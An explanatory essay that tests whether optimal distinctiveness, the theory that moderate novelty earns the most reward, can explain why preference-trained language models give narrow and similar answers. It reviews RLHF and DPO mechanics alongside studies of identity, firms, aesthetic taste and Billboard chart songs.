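# Optimal distinctiveness and the narrowing of preference-trained language models

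## How preference training works, and the explanation under test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each at random according to its probability. The same prompt can therefore produce a different answer each time. But models that developers have tuned on people's ratings often give nearly the same answer. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, in ten wordings and always in a new conversation. Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes it returned came from a set of just 25. Four puns made up about half: the scarecrow outstanding in his field (140 times), the tomato that saw the salad dressing (122), the maths book with too many problems (121) and the atoms that make up everything (119).

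Different models also give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sent the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" fifty times to each of fifteen models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the share was 85.1%. The paper measures this concentration with the effective number of answers, the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the answer shares. A value of 3 is equivalent to three equally common answers. The 617 single-metaphor answers score 1.86. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so without a matched set of human answers, we can't tell how much of this concentration is peculiar to models.

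One possible explanation for the narrowing of preference-trained language models is optimal distinctiveness, a theory from social psychology and the study of markets. It holds that being moderately different from one's peers earns more reward than being the same or very different. If the people who rate model answers also prefer moderate novelty, training on their ratings might push every model towards the same moderately novel answers. Whether it does depends partly on how developers use the ratings.

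### From base model to tuned model

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. A base model continues a passage and has no particular tendency to answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

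Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on example prompts paired with answers, which it learns to imitate. People write some of these answers, and other models write many of the rest. Imitation alone can leave a model repetitive. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model asked ten times for a funny joke after ordinary SFT told the atoms joke three times and a joke about a chicken at a séance four times.

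Next the developers collect ratings. Typically a rater sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one, though in some datasets raters score each answer separately. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses a summarisation dataset of about 64,000 choices, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. Contractors made the choices using a list of criteria for a good summary.

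Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a model writes during training, so a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of a language model with its output layer changed to return a single number, the reward *r*, for a prompt and an answer. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces its use in learning from human feedback to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives

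P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the atoms joke has a reward of 1.2 and a newer joke has a reward of 1.0. From the difference of 0.2, the formula predicts that 55 raters in 100 will prefer the atoms joke. If the difference were 1, it would predict 73 in 100. The prediction depends only on the difference, so it would be the same for rewards of 11.2 and 11.0. Training runs this calculation backwards. If 55 of 100 raters chose the atoms joke, the best-fitting difference is ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

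Two properties of this step matter for the argument about novelty. A difference of 0.2 can come from a hundred people who barely care which joke they hear, or from two camps with strong and opposite tastes, and the formula treats both cases the same. The reward model also scores one answer to one prompt at a time, with no information on how often the tuned model has already given that answer, so the hundredth scarecrow joke gets the same score as the first. The reward model is also an imperfect predictor of what raters prefer. The one that Kirk and colleagues trained picked the summary people preferred in about 76% of test comparisons similar to those in its training data.

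In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that a model can reach the maximum of this objective by putting all its probability on one top-scoring answer, even if several others tie with it. Developers usually subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty. Kirk and colleagues trained on

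score from the reward model − β × KL(tuned model ‖ SFT model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model, taken over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model, and they used 0.05. Suppose the starting model tells each of our two jokes half the time and the tuned model tells the atoms joke nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.37, so the penalty is about 0.018 units of reward. If the atoms joke earns 0.2 more reward than the other, the same shift raises the average reward by 0.08, which is more than the penalty. How far the tuned model shifts depends on the size of the reward difference relative to β.

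Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert derives it from the Bradley-Terry formula. It replaces the reward r with β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices raters made. If the tuned model has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the implied reward difference is 0.14 and the predicted preference is 53%. As in RLHF, a lower β allows the tuned model to move further from the starting model. Here, "preference training" refers to both RLHF and DPO.

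Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which Lambert describes as the newest of the main methods for tuning a base model. A program sets the reward by testing, for example, whether a calculation is right or a piece of code runs correctly, so raters' preferences don't affect it. If answers also narrow at this stage, raters' liking for moderate novelty is not the direct cause.

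### Mode collapse, homogeneity across models, and model collapse

Mode collapse occurs when one model's answers to a prompt concentrate on one or a few possibilities. The mode of a distribution is its most probable value, and the phrase comes from generative adversarial networks, an older family of generative models that often had the same fault. How varied the answers should be depends on the task, so a model that always gives the same capital of France has not collapsed in any troubling sense. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accordingly applies the term only when a model's answers resemble one another more than those in the target distribution do. By that standard, some models vary too much.

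The fault is easy to miss because each of the 140 scarecrow jokes is sound, and a test that grades answers one at a time will pass them all. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that this is true of training in general. The reward rises and each output scores well, while the loss of variety shows up only when many outputs are measured together.

Janus, a pseudonymous author, gave the best-known early report in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with its base model, davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model almost always replied that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% of its probability on each successive word. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model's choices were fairly even. Janus first blamed RLHF but withdrew the claim in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because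 OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. A year later, Kirk and colleagues compared training stages under controlled conditions. They drew sixteen summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts and found that the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in wording and meaning, although a measure of logical contradiction showed no real difference. In a first look at general instructions, they found no meaningful difference and suspected that their measures suited short texts better than long ones.

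Homogeneity across models is the similarity of answers that different models give to the same prompt. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguished it from repetition within a single model. When they asked for a short description of a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, limited each answer to one word so that differences in phrasing would not matter. Across 105 models, *oak* was the answer 95% of the time when the prompt asked for a tree, and *serendipity* was the answer 46% of the time when it asked for any word.

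Neither phenomenon implies the other. One model might always compare time to a river and another always to a thief, which would be mode collapse without homogeneity. Fifteen models might also draw on the same long list of metaphors, so that each rarely repeats itself but all of them produce the same range. An explanation based on raters' taste has to account for both why each model would repeat itself and why raters working for separate companies would push their models toward similar outputs.

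Model collapse is the decay of models trained on text that earlier models wrote, and it is a separate problem from mode collapse. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and the loss can build up from one generation to the next. A tuned model can show mode collapse without ever being trained on machine-made text. The similar names cause confusion even among specialists. One study of how fine-tuning reduces variety appears on one site as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and on another as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. The two problems are connected in practice, since a model that repeats itself produces poor training data for its successors, but the explanation examined here concerns mode collapse and homogeneity across models.

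### The explanation in five premises

The evidence so far seems to fit the theory poorly. The river is a familiar image for time and the scarecrow joke is old, so neither seems moderately novel. A defender of the theory can reply that novelty is always relative to a comparison set, the items an audience has in mind when it judges. An answer that seems stale compared with the model's other answers might still seem fresh compared with most human writing. That reply may be right, but it needs evidence, and it has to fit into a longer argument. The explanation holds only if all five of these premises are true.

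1. Audiences reward moderate novelty. If we plot reward against distinctiveness, meaning how far an item lies from the typical member of its comparison set, the curve should be an inverted U that rises to a peak and then falls. Studies in which reward only rises, only falls, or dips in the middle would count against this. So would a peak that moves so freely from one study to the next that the theory could accommodate any result.

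2. Raters of AI text do the same. Among answers of equal quality, those of middling novelty should get the best ratings. The main rival is typicality bias, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, define as a tendency to favour more typical text. A rater with that bias has no taste for moderate novelty, and ratings would fall steadily as answers became more unusual. Strong disagreement among raters would be a different difficulty, because an average peak might then describe hardly anyone.

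3. Rating works like the audience judgement the theory describes. Market audiences choose among many competing items, and an item can lose by being too much like the others as well as by being too strange. A contractor who compares two answers under written criteria may never feel the first of those pressures. Evidence that raters take no account of what else the model has written, or would judge differently if they could see it, would weaken the analogy even if their scores happened to trace the right curve.

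4. Training on such a preference narrows outputs. An inverted U does not settle this by itself, since many different answers can be equally novel and so equally well rewarded. The premise fails if a model trained on that preference keeps its variety. It also loses most of its force if a reward with no preference about novelty narrows the model just as much, because the narrowing would then come from the optimisation and not from the raters' taste.

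5. The narrowing appears where that preference acts. Variety should drop during preference training and recover when developers change the preference. A large drop during SFT or during reinforcement learning on checkable answers would count against the premise, and so would homogeneity already present in base models. SFT is not a clean control, however. Raters chose some of the examples that shaped text-davinci-002, and when a preference-trained model writes the example answers, its raters' taste can reach the next model by imitation. A drop at SFT is damaging to the extent that the examples came from neither route.

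## Optimal distinctiveness as a theory of identity and of markets

The social psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed optimal distinctiveness in 1991 to explain why people identify strongly with some of the groups they belong to and hardly at all with others. Researchers who study firms later used the same phrase for a claim about competition. The explanation of why language models narrow depends on the market version, because a rater judges an answer rather than joining it as a person joins a group. Since the two versions share a vocabulary, evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

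### Brewer's two needs

Brewer's theory holds that people have two opposing needs: inclusion, a sense of belonging with others like them, and differentiation, a sense of being distinguishable from others. Very large groups meet only the need for inclusion. Being human, for example, doesn't distinguish a person from anyone else. People who identify with no group are distinct but lack a sense of belonging. Medium-sized groups can meet both needs because their members resemble one another and differ, as a group, from outsiders. Brewer predicted that people would identify most strongly with groups of about that size. In the interview *Optimal Distinctiveness Theory*, Leonardelli, who reviewed the theory with Brewer in 2010, says sports fans are the first example that comes to mind. Fans of a team have many fellow supporters and are clearly different from those who support other teams.

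What counts as middling depends on who else is present. Leonardelli points out that being a psychologist distinguishes nobody at a psychology conference, so being a social psychologist is the better fit there. At a meeting of the whole university's faculty, being a psychologist offers both inclusion and difference, and the sub-discipline is too narrow. The needs also rise and fall. A newcomer to a group mostly wants to be sure of belonging. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Belonging* explains that the need to stand apart becomes more noticeable as people feel more included. Brewer added that the best level of inclusiveness for any one person depends on how steeply each need rises, which varies with cultural norms, upbringing and recent experience.

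*Simulating Relational Event Histories* (2024), which models how social ties form over time, gives the theory a simple mathematical form. Each actor *i* has an ideal level of distinctiveness d\*_i and a current level d_i(t), and the actor's dissatisfaction is |d_i(t) − d\*_i|. An actor whose ideal is 0.4 is equally dissatisfied at 0.3 and at 0.5. That actor's satisfaction peaks at 0.4 and falls on either side, much like the inverted U that the explanation of narrowing requires. But the peak is an assumption of the model. Its location can also differ between actors, and only the actor judges the result.

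Brewer's initial laboratory experiment supported part of the theory. How strongly people identified with a group depended on the combination of its size and depersonalisation, the sense of being an interchangeable member of a category. *Individuality within the group* later tested whether people avoid brands that most members of their own group use. In its first experiment, with 86 participants, people with a high need for uniqueness were less likely to buy such brands when the group was homogeneous and the product was relevant to identity. The restriction to identity-relevant products makes sense on Brewer's account, because taste in music is more likely than a choice of bicycle light to mark someone as a particular kind of person.

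The theory makes no prediction about products that people merely evaluate. The needs it describes concern the self, and a person can find a joke funny without wanting it as part of their identity. In a grant summary from the 1990s, Brewer proposed that distinctiveness affects which groups people identify with, independently of how positively they regard membership. Rating a joke or a summary is only an evaluation, so Brewer's proposals are consistent with raters preferring either the most ordinary answer or the strangest.

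### From people to firms

Deephouse (1999), in *To be different, or to be the same?*, made a comparable argument about firms, under the name of strategic balance. A firm that resembles others in its industry is easy to recognise as a proper member of it. This acceptance, called legitimacy, helps the firm obtain money, supplies and customers on better terms. But a firm that resembles many others must also share their market with them. Becoming more different reduces this crowding, which most of the literature calls competition, but puts the firm's legitimacy at risk. Deephouse reasoned that intermediate similarity lets a firm balance the two pressures. Zhao and Glynn (2022), in their review of the field, *Optimal Distinctiveness*, quote the resulting advice that firms should be "as different as legitimately possible".

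Zhao and Glynn describe this as an extension of Brewer's framework from individuals to organisations. Some of the framework carries over. Both theories have two opposed pressures, treat the extremes as disadvantageous, and make the best position depend on who the individual or organisation is compared with.

Brewer located both pressures inside the person, whereas in the market theory they come from investors and customers who accept or doubt the firm and from rivals who want the same business. A firm can therefore lose support for being too unusual, or lose business to similar rivals, whether or not its owner wants to belong or stand out.

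The market theory also involves a stricter trade-off between similarity and difference than Brewer's does. A social psychologist at Leonardelli's conference is similar to one set of people and different from another, so a single identity can provide a good deal of both. Deephouse's firm is compared with one set of peers, so any increase in difference is an equal loss of similarity.

Zhao and Glynn warn that it is a fallacy to infer how organisations behave from the tendencies of individuals. The same caution applies to audiences. If people in an experiment prefer to belong to small, distinct groups, that is evidence about their identities, but it is not direct evidence that they prefer moderately novel jokes. The claim that audiences reward moderate distinctiveness therefore needs its own evidence.

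Few early studies followed up on Deephouse's claim, and their results were mixed. The replications in *Strategic similarity and firm performance* later tested it in 155 manufacturing industries in China, using two methods of analysis, and reproduced the strategic balance result only in some contexts. The pattern appears to be real in some industries but not a general law of markets.

### Screening before choosing

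Strategic balance does not explain how an audience could reward sameness and difference at the same time. The sociologist Ezra Zuckerman proposed an explanation based on how audiences search. An audience usually has more offers than it can examine, so it first uses categories to discard those that do not look like real candidates, which rewards conformity. It then compares the rest, which rewards difference. Someone who needs a plumber will skip an advertisement that could be for either a plumber or a sculptor. Among the advertisements that are plainly for plumbers, a special skill or faster service is an advantage.

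In Zuckerman's account, the audience need not like moderation, which matters for the premise about raters. People can insist on a recognisable candidate and then prefer the most distinctive of those that qualify, and the winners will still be moderately distinctive. An inverted U in an audience's choices could therefore reflect either a taste for the middle or a strict filter followed by a taste for the unusual. Zuckerman returned to the contrast between conformity and differentiation in a 2016 handbook chapter, *Optimal distinctiveness revisited*, which proposed a single framework for individuals and organisations.

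Hsu, Hannan and Koçak (2009), in *Multiple Category Memberships in Markets*, explain that misfit products are penalized partly because people use established categories to make sense of products and find it harder to place one that mixes features from several. Zuckerman (1999), in *The categorical imperative*, looked for this penalty in the stock market, where companies are the products, industries are the categories and securities analysts are the critics who guide investors. He reported that shares in American firms from 1985 to 1994 traded at a discount when the analysts who followed a firm's industry did not cover the firm.

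That evidence has not held up well. *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative* (Goldfarb and Yan, 2021) repeated the analysis and could not reproduce two of the three sets of results. Using data Zuckerman shared, Goldfarb and Yan traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original and to differences between analyst databases. The results were also not robust across a wide range of plausible assumptions or in a later period. In any case, the original analysis tested only whether misfits are penalized during screening, not whether difference helps the firms that pass it.

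The reasoning can hold without its best-known test, and recent work on shopping uses a version of it. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) argues that standing out from the most similar competitor should help a product most when it fits the shopper's query. If a product fits but looks like its neighbour, the shopper could as easily choose either. If it looks striking but fits poorly, the shopper notices it but can't be sure it is relevant. The argument depends only on the value of being different rising with fit, so it can hold even if shoppers take in fit and appearance together rather than in two separate mental stages.

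### When the middle is the worst position

*What's the value of being different when everyone is?* (Haans, 2019) showed that two opposed forces do not necessarily make performance peak at moderate distinctiveness. Several earlier studies had found the reverse, a U-shaped pattern in which moderately different firms did worst. In one, new law firms were least productive when their employment systems departed moderately from the industry's norms. In others, platforms with intermediate positions performed worst, and young firms did badly when they tried to balance efficiency and novelty. Researchers mostly explained both patterns with the same two forces, legitimacy and crowding.

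Haans solves this by specifying how each force changes with distance from the average firm. Legitimacy holds up at first, because audiences accept a range of behaviour around the norm. Beyond that range it falls sharply, then levels off once audiences have stopped considering the firm. Crowding also falls and then levels off. Most firms cluster near the average, so leaving the cluster removes many close rivals, but moving further away removes few more.

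Both curves are S-shaped, and Haans draws them with the logistic function, logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). With x for distinctiveness, running from 0 at the average firm to 1 at the far end, one of the two examples is

legitimacy = logistic(4 − 12x)

crowding = logistic(6 − 10x)

performance = legitimacy − crowding

| Distinctiveness | Legitimacy | Crowding | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
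| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.73 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The last column is U-shaped, and only its shape matters because the zero point is arbitrary. The typical firm has full acceptance but many rivals, and the extreme firm has neither acceptance nor rivals. Firms in the middle do worst because legitimacy falls faster than crowding. Legitimacy drops to one half at a distinctiveness of 0.33, but crowding does not drop that far until 0.6, so a firm between those points has lost most of its acceptance and kept most of its rivals.

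Exchanging the coefficients makes legitimacy logistic(6 − 10x) and crowding logistic(4 − 12x). Every value in the last column changes sign, so performance is 0.02, 0.61 and 0.02. Crowding now falls before legitimacy does, so the firm in the middle faces little crowding while keeping most of its legitimacy, and performance follows an inverted U. Both examples have the same two opposed forces, and the order in which they weaken determines whether the middle is the best position or the worst.

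Haans notes that Deephouse assumed that distinctiveness reduces both legitimacy and competition linearly. The difference between two straight lines is another straight line, so performance would have no peak, and the best position would always be at one end or the other. A peak needs a bend, and the range of acceptable behaviour supplies one. Suppose x is distinctiveness, crowding is 1 − x, and legitimacy stays at 1 until x reaches 0.4, then falls twice as fast as crowding. Performance, which is legitimacy minus crowding, rises from 0 to 0.4 at the edge of the range and is back to 0 at x = 0.8. The best position is then as different as legitimately possible, and its location depends entirely on where the audience's tolerance ends.

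The result also depends on how the forces are combined. Haans subtracts crowding from legitimacy, so a firm that nobody accepts can do as well as the typical firm if it has no rivals. Zuckerman's account of screening suggests multiplying instead, because an offer that fails the screening gains nothing from being different. With the coefficients that gave the U, legitimacy × (1 − crowding) is about 0.002, 0.032 and 0.0003 at the three points, which is an inverted U. So even when the strength of each force is known, the shape of the curve can depend on whether the audience screens offers before choosing.

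### A test in the Dutch creative industries

Haans expected the shape of the relationship between distinctiveness and performance to depend on how much the firms in a category differ from one another. When firms are all alike, audiences have a clear idea of what a member looks like, so even a small departure reduces a firm's legitimacy. It also does little to reduce competition, because the firm is still close to its rivals. Haans therefore predicted a U-shaped relationship in these categories. When firms already differ widely, the average is a poor guide to what a member should be, and audiences may even expect some difference. But rivals are spread over the whole market, so a firm that moves away from some comes closer to others. Haans predicted a mild inverted U in these categories.

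Haans studied the websites of 69,188 firms in the Dutch creative industries, from architecture to the performing arts. He used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to describe each website as a mixture of 100 topics. A firm's distinctiveness is the absolute difference between its weight on each topic and its industry's average weight, summed across topics. If a design studio gives 30% of its text to corporate identity where the average is 20%, and 5% to video where the average is 15%, those two topics add 0.2 to its score. The spread of topic weights within an industry measures how heterogeneous the industry is. Art galleries and architecture were among the most homogeneous, while industrial design and the performing arts were very heterogeneous.

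Revenue data came from a survey with 2,279 usable responses. In homogeneous categories, the relationship between distinctiveness and revenue was clearly U-shaped. Firms with a distinctiveness of 0.79, close to the overall average of 0.88, were least likely to be in the top revenue bracket (€100,000 a year or more). Their chance was 13.5%, compared with 21.7% for firms one and a half standard deviations to either side. The chance of being in the bottom bracket (under €12,500) peaked at 30.7% at almost the same distinctiveness, compared with 21.2% on either side.

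As categories became more heterogeneous, the U flattened and then disappeared, but the predicted inverted U did not appear. In the most heterogeneous categories, distinctiveness had no detectable effect on the chance of high revenue. The difference between homogeneous and heterogeneous categories was greatest for very distinctive firms. A revenue model, which Haans advises reading with caution, estimated that these firms earned €150,000 to €250,000 a year in homogeneous categories and €12,500 to €25,000 in heterogeneous ones.

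Haans measured neither legitimacy nor crowding. The U fits the proposed mechanism, but other mechanisms could produce it, and only part of the prediction succeeded because the inverted U did not appear. The data cover a single point in time, so revenue might explain distinctiveness if firms with high revenue can better afford an unusual identity. Only 3.9% of the firms that Haans contacted completed the survey, and 83% of the respondents were freelancers, although respondents and non-respondents had similar distinctiveness scores. Website text is partly self-promotion, and a firm may describe itself as more unusual than it is.

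Even with those limits, the study is a counterexample to any general rule that moderate distinctiveness improves performance. Haans points out that it also raises a puzzle about stability. If being very different helps a firm in a homogeneous category, other firms should try it, which would make the category heterogeneous and remove the advantage.

### What a prediction requires

Zhao's (2022) book *Optimal Distinctiveness* describes the phenomenon as highly contextualised and dynamic. This is a fair description of the evidence, but it also makes the theory easy to fit to any result afterwards. The theory makes predictions only when the researcher states in advance who is judging, what they are comparing and how strong each force is.

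The audience matters because people want different things from an offer. Zuckerman (2017), in *The Categorical Imperative Revisited*, accepts that the pressure to fit a category varies with the audience's aims, with its theory of value (its idea of what makes an offer good), and with how easily people can try unconventional offers and learn from the experience. In a dissertation on Udemy, a market for online courses, Aldhafeeri (2026) found that the value of a distinctive course depended on the learner's expertise and on how far the course lay from the instructor's own field. A curve averaged over beginners and experts could therefore peak at a level of distinctiveness that suits neither group.

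The comparison set matters because researchers use different benchmarks. Zhao and Glynn note that most studies measure distance from the average member of a category. Some instead measure distance from an exemplar, a member that is unusually well known or successful. The two measures can give different results, since a close copy of an unusual hit is far from the average but near the exemplar. A firm can also belong to several sets at once. *Categorically Right?*, by Janisch and Vossen, studies firms on Amazon Launchpad, a marketplace for new ventures, that sell in quite different product categories, so a single firm's identity may be judged against several standards. The choice of comparison set can also change the apparent result for songs and stories.

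Comparison sets also change over time. Zhao and Glynn report a study of 78 emerging categories in the American video game market. Early in a category's life, new games sold better the more they conformed. As the category developed, a moderate level of difference became best. The proposed explanations were growing knowledge of the exemplar, consumers tiring of similar games, and tougher competition. A claim about the best level of novelty should therefore specify when it applies as well as which category it covers.

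The strength of each force is the hardest of these to establish, because researchers usually observe only performance. Haans's two examples show that some pair of curves will fit whatever shape the data take. A real test would estimate legitimacy and crowding separately, for instance by asking whether people recognise an item as a member of its kind and by counting its close competitors. Intuition is an unreliable substitute for these estimates. *To be different or to be the same*, a study of small firms, found that resembling their peers benefited firms only where their markets overlapped, although crowding should make similarity most harmful there. Where a small firm's market overlapped with the industry leader's, the overlap could cancel the benefit of resembling the leader.

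Raters of model answers may also feel no crowding, which would remove one of the forces. Performance in Haans's first example would then equal legitimacy, which falls from 0.98 at the most typical position to 0.12 halfway out and almost zero at the far end, so the most typical item would perform best.

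## Whether audiences reward moderate novelty

Psychologists studied the inverted U in people's tastes before researchers studied it in markets. In 1971 Daniel Berlyne proposed that people find an image or a piece of music most pleasing when it is moderately complex. In *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online*, Jing, DeDeo and colleagues (2019) treat Berlyne's curve and optimal distinctiveness as versions of one "balance theory" of novelty and familiarity. The first premise, that audiences reward moderate novelty, holds only if some form of this theory is true. The evidence comes from experiments in which people rate how much they like something and from records of what large audiences chose.

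### Liking, complexity and familiarity

In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed that merely exposing people to something can make them like it more, which seems to contradict the curve. Jing and colleagues add that this happens even when people are unaware of the exposure. If this mere-exposure effect had no limit, people would always like the most familiar item best, and the curve would have no peak.

Both findings can hold if the first few encounters make a strange thing likeable and many more make it dull. An experiment would then show a peak only if its items ranged from too strange to too familiar. With a narrower range, liking would only rise or only fall with familiarity. This makes the inverted U hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the missing half lies outside the range tested. It therefore matters where each study's peak is and how many items lie on either side of it.

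The two psychologists also measured different things. Zajonc exposed people to groups of words, while Berlyne, in his early experiments, showed them geometric shapes and asked how interesting the shapes were. People can find a shape interesting without liking it. Berlyne's later curve concerns complexity, which is a property of the item, whereas novelty depends on what the audience already knows. A fugue is complex, but not novel to a pianist who has practised it for a month. *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* (Güçlütürk and van Lier, 2019) describes an experiment in which familiarity increased liking for music whatever its complexity.

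According to Güçlütürk and van Lier, many studies of musical complexity found an inverted U, with liking highest at moderate complexity, but others did not. In one study, liking rose with complexity, judgements of beauty followed an inverted U, and judgements of pleasantness fell. In another, jazz musicians' liking was unrelated to complexity, while bluegrass musicians liked complex excerpts less. The wording of the question and the choice of judges can therefore both change the result.

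### How two opposite tastes can produce a peak

Average ratings can also follow an inverted U when no individual's ratings do. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) showed 30 people 144 computer-generated grey patterns of circles, hexagons, squares or triangles. Participants saw each pattern for one second and rated how much they liked it from one to nine. In a second session, they rated its complexity. Averaged over all participants, liking followed an inverted U as complexity increased.

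The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar ratings, and found that two groups fitted the data best. Twenty people liked the patterns less as complexity increased (a correlation of −0.79), and ten liked them more (0.87). The groups hardly differed in how complex they thought the patterns were, so the disagreement was about taste.

For example, let x be a pattern's complexity, from 0 for the simplest to 1 for the most complex. Suppose liking is 1 − x² among people who prefer simple patterns and 1 − (1 − x)² among people who prefer complex ones.

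| Complexity | Liking, simple-preferring group | Liking, complex-preferring group | Average, equal groups | Average, first group twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Both averages peak between the extremes, although everybody's favourite is at one end. The peak is at 0.5 when the groups are the same size and at 0.33 when the first is twice as large. Each group's curve has to bend to produce this peak, because two straight lines would average to another straight line. Here liking falls slowly near a person's favourite and faster further away, so both groups can tolerate the middle. The paper describes its two groups with straight lines, which can't produce the curve in the average, so the real preferences must bend as well.

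A model with two groups fitted the ratings much better than a single inverted U, but the researchers had formed the groups from those same ratings, which gives that model an advantage. The sample of thirty people was also small. Güçlütürk and van Lier later analysed ratings from 353 people, who had each heard 25 fifteen-second excerpts from little-known songs. Two groups again fitted best, with 190 people preferring complex songs and 163 preferring simple ones. The overall average showed no significant curve because these opposite tastes nearly cancelled out, so averaging can hide preferences as well as create a false peak. However, the songs ranged from punk to avant-garde classical, so some of the split may reflect taste in genres.

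Some people probably do prefer the middle. Güçlütürk and van Lier mention an experiment with fractal-like images that found four groups: one whose liking rose, one whose liking fell, one that preferred intermediate images and one with no particular preference. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* reports an inverted U in both of its groups. Non-musicians liked chords of low complexity best, while musicians liked low and medium complexity about equally. Each curve is a group average, though, and could hide a further split within the group.

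### Songs that reached the chart

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?* (Askin and Mauskapf, 2017), a study of nearly 27,000 songs that appeared between 1958 and 2016 on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly ranking of the most popular US songs. Askin and Mauskapf predicted that songs would do best if they sounded somewhat different from their competitors.

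For 25,102 of the songs, they had eleven measurements from the Echo Nest, a music-analysis company, including tempo, key, how suitable a song is for dancing and how likely it is to be acoustic. They rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1 and treated a song's eleven values as a vector, which gives its position among all the songs. The similarity of two songs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

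They then multiplied the two songs' raw similarity by the similarity of their genres. If a rock song and a folk song have a raw similarity of 0.75, and the two genres have a similarity of 0.8 that year, the result is 0.6. A song's typicality is its average similarity to every song on the chart in the year before its debut. Typicality averaged 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and ranged from 0.26 to 0.92.

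The statistical model predicts the highest position a song will reach, taking into account its genre, record label, period and musical features and the artist's earlier hits. With t for typicality, the part of the prediction that concerns us is

7.672t − 6.805t²

A higher value means better odds of reaching any given chart position. The curve is an inverted U that peaks at a typicality of 7.672 / (2 × 6.805), or about 0.56, which is four standard deviations below the average song. For nearly every song on the chart, being less typical was associated with more success, and only a few very unusual songs were penalized for being too different. The peak is near the middle of the range of scores, where there are very few songs, though Askin and Mauskapf describe it as the middle of the typicality distribution. Their example of an optimally different song, the Beatles' "Come Together", had a typicality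 of 0.66. That is more than two standard deviations below the average for its year, but still more typical than the peak.

The effect is modest. From the formula, a song with a typicality of 0.75 has about 19% better odds of reaching any given position than one at the average of 0.81. It also stays on the chart for about 11.5 weeks rather than 11. In a separate analysis of weekly movements, songs that were one standard deviation more typical fell by an extra 0.6 places a week.

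The effect also appears in some periods and not in others. Askin and Mauskapf found no significant relation between typicality and success in the decade before or the decade after Billboard changed how it counted sales in 1991. The inverted U reappeared for 2001 to 2010. They regard this as ordinary historical variation, and the change around 1991 was no larger than many others in their data. But an effect that disappears for twenty years is unlikely to be a general law of how audiences respond to novelty.

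Every song in the main analysis had reached the Hot 100. To see what difference this made, Askin and Mauskapf collected about 40,000 songs from the same genres and years that had not charted. More typical songs were more likely to chart. When they corrected for this selection, the inverted U among charted songs remained, peaking at about 0.64 on a typicality measure covering all the songs.

A single preference for moderate novelty can't easily explain both results. On that measure, uncharted songs by artists who never reached the Hot 100 had an average typicality of 0.78, so most of them were also on the typical side of the peak. If listeners simply preferred songs closer to the peak of 0.64, more typical songs should have been less likely to chart, but they were more likely to. Zuckerman's account of screening before choosing fits better, with entry to the chart as the screening stage. But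 record companies and radio stations decide which songs most people hear, so they may be doing the screening instead of listeners. Jing and colleagues point out that belief in the inverted U could be self-fulfilling if companies invest in moderately novel works because they expect those to succeed.

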